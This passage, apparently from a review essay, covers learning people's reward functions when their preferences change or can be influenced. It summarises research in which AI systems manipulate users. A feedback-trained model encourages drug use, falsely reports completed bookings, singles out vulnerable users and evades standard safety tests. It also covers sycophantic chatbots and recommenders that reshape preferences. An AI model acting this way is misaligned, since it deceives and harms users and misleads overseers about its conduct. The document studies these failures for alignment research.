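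The AI also has to know what else the person could have chosen. Suppose someone gets a reward of 0 from a quiet evening, −1 from jazz and −3 from classical music. If the AI asks, "Jazz or classical?" and they must pick one, they say "jazz" about 88% of the time with β at 1. If they could decline both, they would say "jazz" about 26% of the time. An AI that wrongly thought they could decline would take their frequent answers of "jazz" as evidence that they prefer it to a quiet evening.

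Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an option set the AI can't observe is risky for this reason. An AI that makes an offer knows the options because it wrote them, but it doesn't know ψ in the same way, because ψ depends on what the person thinks will follow from a "yes". Someone who doubts that the AI will ever book the concerts is choosing between chocolate and nothing. A single formula therefore doesn't determine what an answer means, but to use it, the AI's designers have to write down the assumptions that do.

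### What people know about their own reward

All these methods give people a reason to report what they believe about their reward function, but that belief may be wrong. The buprenorphine patients, for example, underestimated their later craving.

Suppose people can tell whether a description of a reward function fits them 80% of the time, but feel sure every time. The large stake and small reward for "yes" give them good reason to be honest. They will say "yes" to their true reward function about 80% of the time and to a false one about 20% of the time, so a "yes" should raise the AI's probability that r is their reward function from 1% to about 4%. An AI that assumed perfect self-knowledge would raise it to about 99%, as it did with the craving person. A larger stake wouldn't help unless it also made people think harder.

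The 80% figure is probably too high if r is a complete reward function, since nobody has ever seen one written down. People are likely to do better on narrow questions about familiar things, such as whether they would rather go to a concert or have a quiet evening tonight.

A person's answer is less informative when the reward is unfamiliar to them. Someone who has never been to a concert might think a ticket is equally likely to be worth $2 or $10 to them. If they care only about the average result, their honest answer in the ticket procedure is $6, the same as that of a regular concertgoer who knows a ticket is worth $6 to them. The AI can't tell the two apart by the price. It could ask how sure they are, or it could give the newcomer one ticket and ask again after the concert, when the answer should be close to $2 or $10.

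## Whether an offer reveals what a person wants or changes it

Suppose the newcomer in the ticket example would have sold a ticket for $6 before their first concert, but asks for $10 afterwards. They may have discovered that they would always have loved concerts. Or the concert may have given them a taste they didn't have before, in which case the AI's free ticket changed the reward function the AI was trying to measure. Most of the methods described so far assume that a person's reward function is the same before and after an offer.

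### Learning what one likes

The price a person asks can change a lot while their reward function stays the same. Suppose many newcomers to concerts each think a concert is equally likely to be worth $2 or $10 to them, so they ask for $6. If they are right about those odds, then after going to a concert half will ask for $2 and half for $10, and the average will still be $6. This is conservation of expected evidence applied to what people believe about themselves. If the average rose to $9, learning could explain the rise only if the newcomers had been too pessimistic; otherwise, the concerts changed what they like.

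Prices alone don't show whether a person was too pessimistic about an offer or the offer changed what they want, but an AI could ask people beforehand how it should treat their later wishes. The newcomer would want the AI to go by the price they name after the concert, since they will know more by then. Someone who avoids heroin would not want the AI to go by their requests after a dose, even if they expect to make them. Asking helps only with changes people can foresee, and the buprenorphine patients did not foresee how strong their craving would be.

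A higher price can also come from a habit, as in the theory of rational addiction, without any change in the reward function.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) think that a change in someone's beliefs generally shouldn't count as a change in their reward function. They are less sure about satiation, as when someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another. But they point out that existing methods of learning rewards don't separate preferences from beliefs, moods and appetites, so they define a person's reward function at a given moment as whatever a good method would infer from the person then. By this definition, almost everyone's reward function changes, given enough time.

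Designers who model beliefs separately would still have to decide how to score outcomes. If the AI's score depends on how good the person thinks things are, the AI can raise its score by deceiving them. To prevent this, the designers could score outcomes by what the person would think of them if the person's beliefs were correct.

### A person with several reward functions

Carroll and colleagues model a person as always being in some cognitive state, which covers everything about them that affects how they evaluate events. The AI's actions can change both the person's situation and their cognitive state. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which assigns a number to every event, including events that happen while the person is in a different state. A sober person and a heroin user can therefore each rate both a sober life and a life on heroin.

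In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob starts in his natural state. Natural Bob gives a reward of −100 to every step with this material and 10 to every step without it. Influenced Bob gives 100 to every step with the material and −100 to every step without it. The table adds up the rewards from ten steps in three ways.

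| What the AI does | Total by natural Bob's numbers | Total by influenced Bob's numbers | Total if each step counts as Bob sees it at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows the material | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Never shows it | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |

An AI that maximises the last column will convert Bob, even though that column may look like the fairest because it counts every moment as Bob experiences it. The AI loses 100 at the first step, when natural Bob objects, and gains 100 at each of the next nine, when influenced Bob is pleased. Converting him scores higher over as few as three steps, with a total of 100 against 30 for not converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks come close to following this rule, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

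Carroll and colleagues argue that giving natural Bob a much larger negative number for being converted doesn't solve the problem, because influenced Bob could raise his own numbers in return, and so on without end. The sum also assumes that the two Bobs' numbers are on the same scale. If we subtract 200 from both of influenced Bob's numbers, he still prefers the material by the same margin, but always showing it now totals −1,000, so the AI leaves him alone. Taylor's objection to the heroin model applies here too.

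The compound reward function in the heroin model is also flawed because it leaves out what the undrugged person thinks of life on the drug. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that writing a person's state into a single reward function either amounts to judging each step as the person does at the time or leaves open whose evaluation should count.

Changing the story can reverse people's judgement of what the AI should do. In another of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she wants the AI to nudge her, even when she is tired. The numbers in her example are exactly the same as in Bob's. Many people would side with natural Bob but with energised Diana, and no rule based only on the numbers can do both.

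### Eight rules for whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules that an AI could follow when a person's reward function can change. The table shows what an AI following each rule would do with Bob over three or more steps, and a weakness of each rule.

| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | Does the AI convert Bob? | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Yes | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
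| Final | The person's at the end | Yes | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person's at the start | No | Holds people to views they might have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | No | Gives up on helping people improve their own values |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not affect how it develops | No | Often allows only inaction |
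| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | No | Overlooks later harm |
| Privileged | One that the designers choose | Only if they choose influenced Bob's | Someone has to make the choice |
| Unambiguous benefit | All of them: each must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | No | Often allows only inaction |

Scoring everything by Bob's initial reward function protects him only because he starts in his natural state. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him that way, and it would convert him again if he recovered.

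The initial rule can lead an AI to change someone's reward function. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and his reward is −10 per step, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved. The natural-shifts and myopic rules give the same result.

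Making the AI plan less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent unwanted influence either. An AI will use conspiracy theories to influence Bob only if it plans several steps ahead, because they reduce its reward at first and increase it later. But an AI that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, which brings immediate reward and loses the user's trust later, while an AI that plans further ahead may not.

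The two most cautious rules avoid all these results but would also stop the trainer from ever nudging Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

Carroll and colleagues argue by example, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. A rule that is useless for a personal trainer might suit a news feed. The model also can't directly express a preference about how one's preferences change, and the undrugged person's wish not to become an addict seems to be such a preference. Carroll and colleagues don't think the problem is hopeless, since people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change. But their examples assume that the AI already knows every reward function a person could have and what would bring it about. An AI that had to learn these from people's responses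 to offers would be in a worse position.

### Altering a person to fit a reward function

Armstrong's extreme case is an AI that can operate on a person's brain. Even if its only goal is to serve the values the person already has, it has a reason to operate.

Suppose someone's mistakes leave them with an average reward of 0.4 per step, and they could get 0.5 if they always chose best. An operation that made them perfectly rational would gain them 0.1 per step by their own reward function. The operation doesn't change that function, so all eight rules in the table would allow it, including the two that are cautious about Bob. An AI that compared the person's values before and after would find no difference, although it had replaced the way they make every decision.

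Most people would refuse the operation, because they care about remaining themselves and about not being forced. These concerns are hard to write into a reward function. If rewards range from −1 to 1 per step, a single penalty at the time of the operation can lower the reward by at most 2, and a gain of 0.1 per step makes up for that after twenty steps. The reward function would have to subtract more than 0.1 at every later step because the person had been altered. It would then value the same life differently depending on whether the AI had intervened, which makes it a compound reward function. Designers who ruled out compound functions to protect the heroin user would also rule out this way of representing a wish to be left alone.

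An AI could learn of such a wish by letting the person refuse. It would have to ask before operating, because the operation determines how the person behaves afterwards.

### Systems that learn from approval

Many existing AI systems learn from people's approval, which can be easier to win by pleasing someone than by helping them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when developers train a language model on ratings from its own users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they trained the model towards the conversations with the best ratings and away from those with the worst, then collected new conversations.

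The conversations were of four kinds. Some users talked about a personal problem, such as a temptation to use drugs. Some asked for a booking that the model couldn't make because its booking tool returned an error. Some wanted advice on whether to do something harmful, and others asked about politics. The original model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, except for some of its advice on harmful actions. Harmful behaviour appeared in all four kinds of conversation within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as training went on.

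In one conversation, a chef who had promised his wife he would stay off heroin after an overdose asked whether to take a little before a food critic's visit. The trained model told him it was a great idea. In the booking conversations, it claimed to have made reservations when the bookings had failed, and users couldn't see the failure. It also encouraged an organ transplant patient to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents rejection. The patient skipped it and reported feeling wonderful.

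The researchers designed the transplant case to resemble a short-term reward for a harmful act. Simulated users who took the harmful action had a pleasant experience, which could raise their later ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, calls this setup unrealistic. It also reports the same kinds of harm in another model family, Google's Gemma 2, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

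Williams and colleagues then made only some users vulnerable. The model could see notes on each user's history, which described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sound advice.

Seeking approval gives a model an incentive to treat vulnerable users differently. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and approve only of encouragement, while the rest approve only of sound advice. A model that always gives sound advice wins approval 98% of the time, one that always encourages wins it 2% of the time, and one that can tell the users apart wins it every time. In further tests, where half the users were vulnerable, the model could tell them apart by arbitrary traits or small differences in how they wrote, even when the notes didn't mention gullibility.

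To reduce the harm, the researchers mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this had little effect. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, so it could make a harmful model look safe. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped lying about reservations and began to talk users out of wanting them. It told one user who was worried about subtitles at a film festival that subtitles can be tiring and that it might be better to start with a trailer.

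Standard tests often missed the problem even without the safeguards. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original, presumably because nothing in the tests marked a user as vulnerable.

These experiments show that a model trained on approval will find users who reward bad advice, if there are any, and that a momentary reward for the user is enough to outweigh lasting harm. They can't show how often real people would reward a chatbot for bad advice, since the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. They also can't show a change in anyone's values, because the vulnerable users approved of encouragement from the start. Christiano and Taylor had doubted that a sensible learner would steer people towards convenient answers. The model in these experiments didn't need a theory of what its users valued. Its training rewarded their approval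 directly, which makes the process riggable.

A milder version of this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update within days because the model had become too flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI's account of the episode, says that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users had gone well, and OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery before release. The trial measured whether people liked the model at first, so flattery that appealed to them would have improved the result.

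### What flattery does to people

Experiments with real people can show whether people approve of responses that don't benefit them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) began by measuring how often 11 language models took the user's side. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and in every case the forum had voted that the writer was. The models said that the writer was not at fault in 51% of the posts.

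Two experiments tested the effects. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict of this kind and then an AI's reply, which either supported the person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. They answered as if the conflict were their own. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds, and the researchers randomly chose whether the chatbot was flattering. The table gives the difference between the flattering and unflattering versions on scales from 1 to 7.

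| Outcome | Reading about a conflict | Discussing one's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the flattering version more and were more willing to use it again. An AI that treated their ratings as noisily rational choices would conclude that they value flattery.

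Whether this conclusion is wrong depends on what the participants would say later. Someone who enjoys an evening of reassurance and then loses a friend has probably given up a lasting good for a brief one. But some people may want support more than they want to make peace, in which case their ratings would be accurate. Cheng and colleagues used other people's judgement to decide who was in the wrong, and didn't ask participants weeks later which conversation they were glad to have had.

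The experiments show a change in beliefs rather than in values. People who think they are in the right have less reason to apologise, even if they care about the friendship as much as before. The flattering chatbot also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, so participants had less information on which to base their judgment. Each experiment compared a flattering chatbot with an unflattering one, so some of the difference may come from the unflattering one persuading people that they were wrong.

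### Engagement and stated preference

Social media companies have long ranked posts by predicted clicks, likes and shares, which treats a user's reactions as a guide to what they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm selected for users in 2023 with the most recent posts from the accounts those users followed, and asked the users about both sets.

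The algorithm showed people more emotional posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users reported that these posts made them feel worse about the other side. They did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked. A short-term reward seems to have outweighed their preferences, because people reply to infuriating posts they would rather not have seen. The audit compared two sets of posts that the same people could have seen, so it doesn't show that the algorithm changed anyone's values.

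With all topics combined, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to the most recent posts, so engagement did carry some information about what they wanted. Ranking by stated preferences would have reduced the number of angry and hostile posts, but it might also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

### A month with a companionable AI

Researchers need to ask the same people more than once to find out whether an AI changes what people want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

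The chatbot was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The researchers made it warmer or cooler in small steps by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity or subtracting it. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in a relationship with the user. The cool versions were formal and did none of this. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five settings and a topic, either personal matters or British politics.

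On a scale from 0 to 100, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They had grown a little tired of the warm versions and had come to like the cool ones more than they had at first. They found both equally helpful throughout. An AI that learned from first impressions would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold.

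People grew more attached even as their pleasure faded. Each week, the researchers asked them how sad they were when the conversations ended. Over the month, sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose faster. At the end, people who had used a warm version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future, after adjusting for how inclined they were at the start.

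Psychologists distinguish between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out. Liking and wanting usually rise and fall together, but in addiction wanting can persist while liking declines. Kirk and colleagues used each person's ratings to track how both changed.

| How the person's responses changed | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Liked it more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
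| Liked it less but wanted it more | 23.0% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more without wanting it more | 13.8% |

For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cool one, about one more ended up liking the AI less but wanting it more. Among people who had personal conversations with a warm version, it was about one more in every 11.

The distinction between liking and wanting matters for inferring a reward function because the two show up in different data. Two AIs could observe the same people, make no calculation errors, and still reach opposite conclusions. An AI that learned from how eagerly these people returned would conclude that the conversations were becoming more valuable to them, while one that learned from their ratings would conclude that the conversations were becoming less valuable.

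Of the human studies described here, this one comes closest to showing a change in what people want. Participants were randomly assigned to a warm version, so the difference in later intentions wasn't simply due to the kinds of people who choose companionable chatbots. Learning can explain part of the difference, since someone who had never tried such a chatbot might find that they enjoy it. That fits the 45% who came to like it more and want it more, but not the 23% who wanted it more while enjoying it less, unless they had found some other benefit in it.

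The researchers looked for such a benefit and found little. Warm versions slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, though this effect shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 ± 0.05 standard deviations), loneliness or social connection. These results are also evidence against serious harm, at least over four weeks of short conversations in a study with safeguards.

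Other results weaken the case for a changed reward function. Most of the growth in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may partly be a reaction to the ending. When the study finished, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, but the warm versions as a group got no more goodbyes than the cool ones. The warmest setting also had less effect on attachment than the moderate one. Finally, participants reported their intentions to seek companionship in answer to a question, but we would need to see their later choices to know whether they acted on them.

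Among people who had talked to the chatbot only once, the warm versions had no clear effect on how much they wanted AI companionship a month later. Armstrong's AI likewise offers a single short-term reward for a single answer. If a mild offer, such as a piece of chocolate, affects people as a pleasant conversation does, it would leave the person's reward function much as it was, and the AI's mistakes about it would come from misreading the answer. This comparison doesn't cover heroin or an AI that makes a small offer every day.
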